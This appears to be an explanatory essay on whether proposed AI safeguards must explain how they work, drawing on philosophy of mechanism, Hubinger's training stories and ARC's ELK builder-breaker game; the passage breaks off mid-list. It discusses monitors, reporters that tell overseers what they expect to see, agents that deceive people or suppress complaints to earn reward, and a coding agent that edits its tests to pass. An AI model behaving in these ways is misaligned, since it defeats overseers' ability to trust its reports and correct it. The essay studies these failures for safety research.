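# Whether proposed AI safety mechanisms must explain how they work, not only what they achieve

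## What it means to explain how a safeguard works

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure proposed or used to make an AI system safe, such as a way of training the system, a second program that checks its answers, or a rule about who may use it. People who propose a safeguard nearly always name a result, for instance that the system will refuse to help build a weapon, but they differ greatly in how much they explain what would produce that result. Readers disagree about how much explanation they should give. Some think nobody can rely on an unexplained result once conditions change. Others think a carefully measured result is enough to act on, and that requiring explanations would mostly hold back measures that work.

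An old household thermostat shows the difference between reporting an outcome, restating a goal and explaining a mechanism. Saying that it keeps the room at 20 degrees reports an outcome, which anyone with a thermometer can check. Saying that it has a "temperature-regulating principle" sounds like an explanation but only restates the goal. An explanation of the mechanism is that the thermostat contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends and, at 20 degrees, breaks the circuit that powers the heater. Only this explanation lets someone work out that a lamp next to the thermostat will leave the room cold, because the strip bends with its own temperature and not with the room's.

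### Parts, activities and arrangement

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) looked at how neurobiologists and molecular biologists explain things, and defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. The definition needs activities because a list of parts explains nothing by itself. Penicillin, for example, cures pneumonia through something it does. The arrangement of the parts matters as much. If the thermostat's strip is mounted the wrong way round, it bends towards the contact as the room warms and the heater never stops, even though every part is present and does what it did before.

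Their worked example comes from the nerve cell. A spreading positive charge repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein in the cell's membrane. The corkscrew turns, a pore opens, and sodium ions flow through it into the cell. Each stage leads to the next through an activity that biologists already understand. In a mechanism written as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next, and the account has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity. Accounts also have to stop at some level of detail. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and chemical bonds and seldom go down to quantum physics, and a heating engineer can stop at "bends". The stopping point depends on the field and on what people want the explanation for.

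Later philosophers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) presents several rival versions and a widely accepted minimal one, which defines a mechanism as the parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for the phenomenon. The minimal version leaves out "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. A safeguard's mechanism can therefore be real and still fail two times in three, so describing it does not establish how often it works.

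A safeguard is often easier to discuss in terms of its causal route, the ordered steps that lead from applying it to the safe outcome. Suppose a company puts a monitor, a second AI model, between its chatbot and the public. The route would start with the chatbot writing a harmful answer. The monitor would read the answer and give it a high danger score, ordinary software would withhold it because the score is above a set limit, and the user would never see it.

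### Gaps, and the words that hide them

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* places accounts of mechanisms on a scale from a sketch, which gives some of the parts and activities but leaves gaps, to an ideally complete description, which includes every part, property and activity that bears on any aspect of the outcome. Hardly any account is that complete, and a human reader could do little with one that was. In practice, an account counts as complete when it meets the demands of the people who asked for it.

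A sketch of a mechanism can be useful if it makes its gaps clear. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It showed the energy supply and the place of assembly, but no step that would put the amino acids, the units that make up a protein chain, in the right order. Machamer and colleagues class it as an incomplete sketch. The gap was easy to see, and biologists eventually found the missing activity, a weak chemical bonding between two kinds of RNA.

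A word can hide a gap in an explanation by marking the place of an activity without giving any detail about it. Craver calls such words filler terms, and his examples are "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "cause", "produce", "process" and "represent". "Control" can also be filler in a proposal about AI. For example, "the monitor controls the chatbot's output" doesn't specify whether the monitor blocks answers, rewrites them or reports them to someone. Filler is harmless if its user admits that it is a placeholder, or can replace it on request with a well-understood activity, as with "coding" in DNA. "Channel", the biophysicists' word for the pore in the nerve cell, began as filler. Between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would stand up at annual meetings and ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism. Researchers later isolated the proteins, sequenced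 them and learned a good deal about how they open and close, so the word came to stand for a mechanism they could describe. A phrase that contains only filler, with no part or activity behind it, just restates the goal.

An explanation can also have no gaps and still be false. In 1954 James Watson adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow to explain how RNA makes proteins. He supposed that RNA has holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding chemical bases, that a different amino acid fits into each kind of hole, and that neighbouring amino acids then bond into a protein. Every step makes sense, and the idea fitted the evidence available at the time. Biologists later found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, is much alike across species whose DNA differs widely, so it could hardly have the variety of holes that the idea required.

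Watson's holes are what Craver calls a how-possibly model, a conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the outcome if they existed. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie in between and fit what people already know about the parts. *models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) treats this scale as separate from the one that runs from sketch to complete description, which seems right. The first scale concerns how good the evidence is that things happen as described, and the second concerns how much of the description has been filled in. A causal route may therefore be described in full with little evidence that things happen that way.

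### That it works, that the safeguard does it, and how

Suppose the company finds that harmful answers fell from 40 to 10 per thousand risky requests after it installed the monitor. This outcome evidence shows that harmful answers fell, but not whether the monitor caused the drop. The company may have updated the chatbot in the same week, or the users seeking harmful answers may have gone elsewhere.

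The way to find out whether the monitor is the cause is to change the monitor and nothing else. Craver takes his test for causes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds, roughly, that X causes Y if one could change Y by intervening on X, which means deliberately changing X alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on views of this family, as handles for manipulating effects. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring one on. So the company might send a random half of its requests through the monitor and let the rest bypass it. If far more harmful answers reach users in the unmonitored half, the company has difference-making evidence and knows that the monitor causes the improvement.

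The experiment does not show how the monitor works. The monitor may detect dangerous content, give a high score to any long answer about chemistry, or slow the service so much that people with bad intentions give up. Any of these could produce the same difference between the two halves of the experiment, but only the first would work against a patient user who asked for something dangerous outside chemistry. Snell's law is a clearer example from physics. It gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from water into glass, and one can change the angle of entry and watch the angle of bending change with it, but the law does not explain why light bends.

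Knowledge of this kind can be extremely precise. In 1952 the physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley published an equation for the current across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre as an impulse passes:

$$I = C_M \frac{dV}{dt} + G_K n^4 (V - V_K) + G_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + G_l (V - V_l)$$

The four terms on the right are the current that charges the membrane, the flow of potassium, the flow of sodium, and a small leak of other ions. V is the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance for that kind of ion, and n, m and h vary with voltage and time. One can derive the shape, speed and threshold of the nerve impulse from the equation, and the work won a Nobel Prize. But Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen n, m and h, and their powers, to fit their measurements. One can read m³h as the probability that three particles are all in place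 to let sodium through while a fourth is not blocking it. Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively had such a picture in mind, but they wrote that the equation's success was no evidence for it, since an equation of very different form would probably have predicted the measurements equally well.

Craver's reason for wanting the "how" as well is practical. People who know the mechanism can answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick without losing it in a trap in the tube's floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, they kept following the rule, apparently because they had learned what worked but not why. The rule was harmless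 in the new set-up. Ignorance of a mechanism does damage only when a change matters, but someone who doesn't know the mechanism is badly placed to tell which changes matter.

Not everyone accepts that explaining something means describing its mechanism. Machamer and colleagues do not claim this of all science, and *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that some models of mental abilities, such as recognising objects, meet the standards for a good explanation without being mechanistic. Craver accepts that higher-level explanations exist, but thinks they answer fewer what-if questions than an account that includes the underlying mechanism. The dispute matters for AI because much of what people can currently explain about a safeguard is at a much higher level than the computations inside the model.

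### What is different about a trained model

The AI models at issue are neural networks, each made up of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the weights. The procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. A model's developer often cannot say what in it corresponds to the strip that a thermostat's designer put there on purpose.

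This ignorance is odd, because researchers can inspect the whole network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can know every weight exactly, compute the output for any input, alter the network at any point and repeat an experiment perfectly. They can also read the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output. No biologist has such good access to a living brain. But the numbers come without labels, and individual neurons are poor guides to what they mean, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person.

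In practice, people mostly judge a model by its behaviour on a sample of inputs. Even a large test covers only some of what users might type. Barez and colleagues stress that two models may behave identically but use very different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

### Explaining the design and explaining the model

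Explaining how a safeguard works can therefore mean two things. A design-level account explains how a training method, monitor or rule is meant to bring about safe behaviour. A model-level account explains which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. The route through the company's monitor is a design-level account. One of its steps is that the monitor gives a harmful answer a high score. A model-level account of that step would trace which activations inside the monitor respond to what in the answer and how they lead to the score. Researchers can test such an account by changing the activations and observing the effects. The account has to match the network's inner steps, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish from reproducing its outputs. An account that only reproduces the outputs might be another case like Watson's holes.

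How much a design-level account depends on a model-level one varies with the safeguard. If a laboratory keeps a model on a computer with no network connection, the model cannot send anything over the internet, and this can be explained without knowing what the model computes. If the laboratory trains a model on examples of honest answers, hoping to make it honest, the decisive step is a change in the model's weights. In the design-level account, the model "learns" honesty, but "learns" is a filler term for that step. The model may have learned honesty, or it may have learned to give whatever answers its graders take for honest.

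People generally use an AI model as part of a system, in which software picks among the model's outputs, gives it tools or connects it to other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the model alone may leave the behaviour of the whole system unexplained.

### Worth pursuing, worth believing, safe to rely on

The question of whether a proposal must explain how its safeguard works has at least three versions, and people who seem to disagree may be answering different ones.

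One version of the question is whether a proposal needs an explanation before it is worth pursuing. A sketch is often enough for someone deciding whether to fund six months of research, and they may even welcome the gap, since the research is meant to fill it. Another version is whether people need an explanation before they believe that the safeguard does what its proponents claim. Evidence that the safeguard makes a difference is a serious alternative to explanation here, because a good controlled comparison can show that a safeguard works on the cases compared even when nobody knows how.

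The remaining version of the question is whether people need an explanation before they rely on a safeguard where failure would be grave. This is the hardest version to answer from results alone, because the failures that matter most may arise in untested conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that how precise an explanation must be depends on its use. A rough understanding might be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a safety-critical system may require a much more precise one. Barez and colleagues see the greatest need for model-level analysis where behaviour cannot settle the question, such as when verifying that a capability is absent or that a guarantee holds beyond the tested inputs. They also say that such analysis takes substantial resources, is often incomplete, and does not ensure control even when it finds the right computation.

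## Telling a mechanism from a restated goal

In a mock medical examination in Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a doctor asks the candidate why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power that makes the senses drowsy. Another doctor asks why rhubarb and senna purge the body, and he replies that they have a purgative power. The examiners applaud both answers. Anyone can use this formula to "explain" a drug whose effect they already know, but it doesn't help them predict what an unfamiliar drug will do.

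Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, sorts the complaints that philosophers have made about this answer since Molière's time. One is that if "has a dormitive virtue" only means that opium reliably puts people to sleep, the answer repeats the question. Another is that if it means that opium contains some further thing, nobody can observe that thing except through the sleep itself. The French philosopher Malebranche mocked colleagues who gave fire a separate faculty for everything it does, such as drying, hardening and softening. A further complaint is that the answer lacks causal detail, which pharmacologists can now supply. Opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble some of the body's own peptides and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. Someone who knows this, and not just that opium has a "dormitive virtue", can work out that a drug that blocks those receptors should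 stop opium from working.

### The same fault in AI design

In *Fake Explanations* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes an instructor who turns round a metal plate standing next to a hot radiator before his physics students come in. The students find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. Asked why, they suggest air currents or strange metals, and Yudkowsky imagines one stammering "because of the heat conduction". Heat conduction should make the near side warmer, so a student who uses it to explain the opposite could use it to explain anything. One reader objected that heat conduction, unlike magic, is a real process with equations behind it. That is true, but the student wasn't using them. A physicist who did would see that a plate left there for an hour can't be warmer on the far side, and might guess that someone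 had moved it.

*Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, from the same year, discusses the old theory that a vital force, or élan vital, moves living matter. A believer in the force could not have used it to predict whether a moving hand gives off heat or absorbs it. Yudkowsky lists four signs of a mysterious answer: it ends people's curiosity without helping them predict anything, it has no moving parts, its supporters take pride in their ignorance, and the phenomenon remains as puzzling as before. The lack of moving parts is the most useful sign for judging whether a safeguard comes with a mechanism.

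Yudkowsky found the same habit among people designing AI. In *Say Not “Complexity”* he recalls asking a future colleague, Marcello, how an AI might work out for itself how to solve a Rubik's Cube. Marcello began to answer that it would need "complexity" to do one thing and "complexity" to do another, using the word as filler. The two later agreed to say "magic" whenever they reached a step they did not understand, as in "X magically does Y", to remind themselves that work remained. Yudkowsky suspects that academics feel pressure to hide such gaps, because a model that includes "emergent phenomena" looks more finished than one with a gap marked as unexplained.

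The following year, in *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quoted a proposal for safe AI that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their "innate emotional values", so that human happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI might count tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces as happiness and fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

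Yudkowsky's answer is that telling two things apart is different from deciding which class they belong in. An AI can see perfectly well that a molecular smiley differs from a human face and still count both as smiles. The training examples do not settle the matter, because photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit a rule that includes molecular smileys as well as a rule that excludes them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images, and the number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else is

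$$2^{\left(2^{65536}\right)}$$

However many examples an engineer collects, a vast number of these rules will still fit them all. Which one the AI adopts depends on how it learns. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, which he admits may be untrue, about a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He uses the term "magical categories" for simple words that people mistakenly expect to specify the whole design.

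Later results have weakened part of this argument. Neural networks trained on records of games now play chess, though Yudkowsky had made fun of the idea that one could get a chess program by showing a network winning and losing games. A current language model, asked whether people would want a galaxy of molecular smileys, answers that they wouldn't. These networks evidently learn human categories far more often than the number of possible rules would suggest. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a model can know what people mean without being motivated by it, so designers would still have to connect the knowledge to the motive.

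Whoever is right, Hibbard's plan explains more than "dormitive virtue" does. He named the parts, said what each would do and put them in order, which allowed Yudkowsky to describe a particular way the plan could go wrong. The plan is a sketch of a mechanism, but it doesn't explain its hardest step, which is how to "recognise happiness".

### Four tests

A reader can check for a restated goal by replacing the key term with "whatever produces the result" (for a safety mechanism, "whatever makes it safe") and seeing what information is lost. "Opium works because of whatever makes people sleep" loses almost nothing from the original explanation. The same replacement in Hibbard's plan would lose a camera, a trained recogniser and a reward signal. The test measures only how much the author has said, so Watson's theory of holes in RNA would pass easily even though it was false.

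A reader can also ask what the proposal rules out. The answer is often a matter of degree. Friedrich Wöhler seriously weakened vitalism when he made urea, a substance found in urine, by ordinary chemistry, and one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the theory must therefore have ruled something out. But it ruled out so little that it could hardly have helped a doctor choose a treatment. Someone proposing a safeguard can best answer by naming a result that would make them give up the claim. The company with the monitor might say it would give up its claim if the answers the monitor lets through were as harmful as the ones it blocks.

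The third test is to ask what an engineer would build first. For the monitor, the engineer would collect examples of harmful and harmless answers and train a model to score them. If the engineer would first have to find out what the key term means, the proposal is a research topic. This test can still mislead when the first step is easy. Hibbard's engineer would start with a program that recognises facial expressions and might make good progress for years before reaching the part that worried Yudkowsky.

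The last test is to ask how the safeguard could fail. Someone who knows the parts of a thermostat can work out, for example, that dirt on the contact would keep the heater off. If the proposal only restates the goal, the only failure anyone can describe is not reaching it. It is a bad sign if the proposer would explain any failure by saying that the AI can't have been truly "aligned" or "caring".

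### Truth-seeking and maternal instincts

Elon Musk told Fox News in April 2023 that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because "we are an interesting part of the universe". This is more than a restated goal, because the argument depends on a specific motive and would be lost if "truth-seeking" were replaced with "whatever makes it safe". But finding people interesting would not stop an AI from harming them in other ways. Biologists find mice interesting and still cage, breed and dissect them. Musk also did not explain how training would make an AI care about the universe. An engineer could start by scoring a model's answers for accuracy, but a model can give accurate answers without caring about the universe. The proposal lacks what the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls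 a training story, which is an account of what kind of model the training should produce and why it would.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needs "maternal instincts". He expects attempts to keep AI submissive to fail once it is much cleverer than people. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Applying the replacement test would remove that example and, with it, his reason for preferring care to obedience. His proposal also rules out any plan that depends on people staying in charge by force. He also addressed one possible failure, that an AI able to rewrite itself might delete the instinct. He said most such AIs would not want to, because they would not want us to die.

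That reply only helps once the instinct exists. Hinton said he did not know how to create it technically, and the engineer's question has no answer yet. In human mothers, hormones and the baby's crying act on brain circuits that evolution shaped over millions of years. Hinton did not say what would replace any of these in a neural network, so "maternal instincts" names the result he wants without explaining how to produce it.

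### LeCun, Silver and Sutton, and Byrnes's objections

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, commented that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun calls his own idea objective-driven AI, and it has many more parts. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he describes a system in which a world model predicts what would follow from each possible course of action, a cost module scores the predicted situations, and a third part searches for the course with the lowest total cost. The cost of a predicted situation s is

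$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers fix and the system cannot change. TC comes from a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. A guardrail is a fixed term in the cost. If the world model predicts that a robot's arm will hit someone, the cost rises sharply and the robot chooses another movement.

LeCun's design does well on the tests. An engineer would start with the world model. The guardrail would fail if the world model did not predict the collision, and engineers could measure how often that happens. But the design only specifies where a guardrail goes, and someone still has to write it. That is fairly easy for avoiding a collision, but not for kindness. LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost include a low cost "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy", which is close to what Hibbard proposed in 2001.

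Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, published a critique of LeCun's paper in 2023. He took the architecture seriously and asked what anyone would write in the intrinsic cost. A system that searches for the easiest way to perceive joy may find that drugging people is easier than helping them. The critic, which learns from past situations, may also misjudge new ones, so the system could pursue things that the designers never put in the fixed intrinsic cost. Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write a good cost function and that the paper treats this open problem as a detail. He did not claim that writing one is impossible.

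LeCun usually answers such worries by comparing AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable gradually. Developers would build modest AI systems first and improve the guardrails as they found faults. This is a good answer for a household robot whose faults are small and easy to see, but a weaker one for a system clever enough to hide its faults, or for a first fault too serious to learn from.

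David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, describe a different design in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. A separate neural network would choose and combine these measurements, and adjust the combination in response to her feedback. Silver and Sutton argue that this could also make agents safer. If an agent began to turn the world into paperclips, the system could change its reward "based upon indications of human concern" before the damage went too far.

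An engineer could start building the fitness agent tomorrow, and the proposal includes a step for correcting mistakes, but that step could fail. In a second critique, in 2025, Byrnes argued that an agent rewarded for signs of human satisfaction can get them by pleasing people, but also by deceiving them or stopping them from complaining. The correction depends on signals that the agent has a reason to control, and a more capable agent would control them better. Silver and Sutton accept that adjustable rewards do not guarantee alignment. They also note that gathering experience in the physical world takes time, which may slow an agent's progress. Slower progress might give people longer to notice a problem, but it doesn't explain how the correction would work on an agent that was hiding the evidence.

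### Leaving the problem to AI

Some plans leave the mechanism for AI to find. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team whose goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then have many copies of it work on aligning more powerful systems. There is nothing for the replacement test to replace here, because the plan already amounts to saying that AI will discover whatever makes AI safe. The plan contains no mechanism for making the later systems safe, and OpenAI didn't claim that it did.

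A plan like this is still more than a restated goal. A city that hires an architect doesn't yet have a design for a bridge, but it has a sensible way of getting one if it can judge the architect's work. The tests therefore apply to the automated researcher and to the people checking it. OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems' work, to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods would catch them. Each of these is specific enough for an engineer to begin work on. The plan would fail if the automated researcher, by mistake or on purpose, produced wrong ideas that looked right to its checkers. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, but the idea has persisted, and anyone proposing a new version needs to explain how people would recognise a good answer.

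### When naming the goal is useful

Molière's candidate has defenders. In a passage reproduced in *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), the American philosopher Charles Peirce describes the usual view that the candidate merely reworded the thought. Peirce held that view until his own work led him to reconsider it. Taylor points out that the candidate at least places the cause in the opium rather than in the sleepers or their surroundings, which tells people where to look. The phrase is even more informative when it explains a difference. If Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah, it helps to know that only Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue.

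Some philosophers go further and treat such powers as basic features of the world. Alexander Bird says there are no ten-ton spheres of uranium because uranium is disposed to explode long before it reaches that weight. Taylor thinks an explanation must report something the outcome really depends on, and must also suit the purpose of the person asking. The candidate's answer might therefore satisfy a metaphysician but still be a poor explanation in a clinic, where people want to know the mechanism because it shows them how to intervene.

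This defence works when people are unsure where the cause lies and have something to examine. A company that suspected that its chatbot update had caused the drop in harmful answers would learn something from "it's something about the monitor", and could take the monitor apart to find out more. The defence is much weaker for a safeguard that nobody has built, such as an AI with maternal instincts, because developers have nothing to study in the way Molière's doctors could study opium.

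A stated goal can also serve as a specification if people can check whether a system meets it without relying on the system's own report. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" doesn't explain how to control the temperature, but an engineer can design a thermostat to meet it and then check the result. "The car must stop before it hits a pedestrian" is a usable specification for most purposes. "The AI must care about people" is not yet usable, because an AI that cared and an AI that pretended to care might behave identically in every test that anyone knows how to run.

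A goal without a mechanism can still be a target for research if its author admits that the mechanism is missing and the goal narrows the search for one. Hinton's proposal meets both conditions. He said that he did not know how to create maternal instincts and urged researchers to work on it, and they can start by studying human mothers. Byrnes spends much of his time trying to work out how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion, in the hope that designers could build something similar into AI. He criticises LeCun, Silver and Sutton largely for writing as if this work were nearly done. "Maternal instincts" is a reasonable name for a research programme, but a company could not cite such instincts as a reason to release a model until someone had found out how to produce them.

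## Writing out how a proposed safeguard is meant to work

A proposal can name real components and still leave out its hardest step, as Hibbard's did when it relied on a machine to "recognise happiness". Alignment researchers have two ways of finding a missing step before anyone builds the system. In Hubinger's training stories, the person making the proposal fills in a set of parts. In the builder-breaker method of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, a critic has to describe exactly how the proposal would fail.

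### Training stories

Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI by asking the same few questions about each. The questions did not suit every proposal, and the answers did not show what would have to be true for a proposal to work. In his 2021 post *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, he suggested using training stories instead. A reader's summary, *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, explains that a training story must describe how the model works in enough detail to show how it would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

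A training story has two components. The training goal is a model-level account of a model that does not exist yet. It describes how the desired model would work internally and why such a model would be good to have. The training rationale is a design-level account of why the planned training would produce that model and not another.

Hubinger's example is a network that learns to recognise cats in pictures. His training goal is a network that recognises them by the kind of visual rules of thumb that people use. "A network that labels cats correctly" would be inadequate as a goal because it gives only the outcome. A network might also label cats correctly because it was an agent that valued classifying cats for its own sake. It could do equally well on the training pictures and then resist being switched off, since that would stop it classifying cats. This is far-fetched for a cat classifier,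 but a training story has to rule out alternatives of this sort.

Each component has two parts. The goal needs a specification of the wanted model and an argument that any model fitting the specification would be safe and do the task well. For the classifier, the *Notes* suggest arguing that human visual rules of thumb contain nothing that would take extreme or dangerous actions. The *Notes* also point out that "any" is a demanding requirement, since the argument fails if even one dangerous model fits the specification.

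The rationale needs what Hubinger calls constraints and nudges. Constraints are conditions that every model the training produces must meet, such as fitting the training pictures and being computable by the chosen type of network. The wanted classifier must meet them, but the cat-obsessed agent may too. Nudges are reasons training would favour the wanted model over others that meet the constraints. One could argue, for instance, that a set of visual rules is simpler than an agent with plans and that training tends to find simple solutions. Hibbard's plan had no nudges, so Yudkowsky could ask what would stop Hibbard's machine from counting molecular smileys as smiles.

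The cat story has turned out to be partly false, since researchers now have evidence that image-recognition networks use rules of thumb unlike people's. They could find the error only because the story made a definite claim. How much the error matters depends on which part of the story was wrong. A network with strange visual rules may mislabel some unusual pictures, but it isn't an agent with plans, so the argument that it is harmless still holds. Hubinger wants authors to ask in advance how far training would miss the goal if the rationale were slightly wrong, and whether the failure would be mild or catastrophic.

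When the system is an advanced AI, he also suggests questions for judging the story as a whole. Would every model that fits the goal be good for the world, and capable enough that other models wouldn't quickly displace it? Would the training really produce such a model, and could anyone afford to run it? Capability and cost are easy to forget when discussing safety, but a safeguard that triples the price of training may never be used in practice.

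The template can expose a missing step in a serious proposal. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, from a 2022 programme for new alignment researchers, applied it to several of the eleven proposals and found that two did not specify their training goal well enough. One was to train agents in settings that reward cooperation, while researchers used tools to look inside them. It came with loose arguments that such agents would act cooperatively, but apparently no description of a computation that would keep them cooperative. The other was to restrict an AI to science and engineering, in the hope that it would form no idea of anyone it could deceive. The *Distillation* accepts this as a weak nudge but says it is not enough alone.

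Training stories do not cover proposals without a training step, such as a monitor or a rule about who may use a model. For these, the author can instead write out the steps by which the safeguard is meant to produce its result. Training stories also do not cover attempts to become confident in a model without any account of what it does inside. Someone who thinks outcome evidence can be enough might fairly object that the template assumes they are wrong.

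### Builder and breaker

Authors often miss the flaws in their own explanations of how a safeguard would work. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the Alignment Research Center's work as a game between a builder, who proposes a method of training a model, and a breaker, who describes a case in which the method would fail.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A part called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the AI carries out a series whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these series would keep the diamond safe, but others would let a thief take it while the camera still showed a diamond. The predictor must represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't forecast the false picture. The researchers therefore want to train an extra part, the reporter,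 to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, hoping it will then answer honestly in hard ones. The breaker describes a situation where the predictor understands things about the vault that people do not. The builder says the reporter should learn to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead, which would work out what a person watching the video would believe and answer with that. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data cannot favour the honest one. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's case is impossible. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

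In a later round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates the people watching would get some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a much more careful observer, who checks for the hundred software faults that a human operator might have exploited. This reporter would answer perfectly in training but could still miss a trick that only an AI would think of.

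Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to argue that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew better, not just that the AI might do something bad. But neither player has to start with every detail. The builder may offer a broad idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that is difficult, the builder fills in more detail. Both must be able to be more precise when asked, much as a mathematician can leave a proof informal if they expect they could formalise it.

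One case, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat a proposal in this game. Christiano and colleagues set such a strict standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The standard is too strict for someone deciding whether to install a monitor next month, since hardly any practical safeguard would meet it. That person can still test for the breaker's case or guard against it in another way.

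### The 2022 contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to act as builders. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample the center had already described. The strategy did not have to solve the problem, but a breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it.

The rules allowed some vague entries. An entrant could describe a broad idea and then give a new counterexample showing why nothing of that kind could work. Without a counterexample, the center wanted enough precision to know how to implement the strategy "without wondering if that's really what you meant". An entrant could also submit a loose idea with one very specific instance of it. Entrants could send in rough outlines first, and the organisers would try to tell them whether the idea might qualify and what to clarify.

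The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the full $50,000. Most entries explored approaches the center had also considered, and the organisers said they had underestimated how similar the entries would be.

Several entries suggested rewarding a reporter for giving more varied answers, because an honest reporter distinguishes between a safe diamond and a faked picture, while one that imitates people gives the same answer to both. A bad reporter could earn the same reward by using the predictor's internal numbers to pick at random one of the situations that would fit the video. The center had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these entries received an honourable mention.

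Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and gets faster with each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. An honest reporter would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but a reporter that imitates people would say the diamond was gone after the ninth and safe after the tenth. The center replied that the predictor might store its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump as well.

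The center published a counterexample to every prizewinning approach, although it was not sure that one of the counterexamples was computationally possible. So most of the money went to ideas that the organisers thought they could break. The entries were still worth paying for, because they were precise enough to show which problems a better idea would have to overcome. The organisers admitted to many "fuzzy judgment calls" and warned that an entry without a prize was not necessarily poor.

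### A penalty for tampering with tests

The same methods apply to much more ordinary safeguards. A coding agent is an AI model that writes and edits software largely by itself. Suppose a developer trains one by giving it a point whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. On hard tasks, the agent finds that it can also earn the point by changing the tests. The developer adds a detector, a program that looks for such changes, and deducts points whenever it catches the agent tampering. The developer expects this to make the agent honest when customers use it. The causal route has five steps:

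1. During training, the agent tampers often enough for the penalty to have an effect.
2. The detector catches the tampering and rarely flags honest work.
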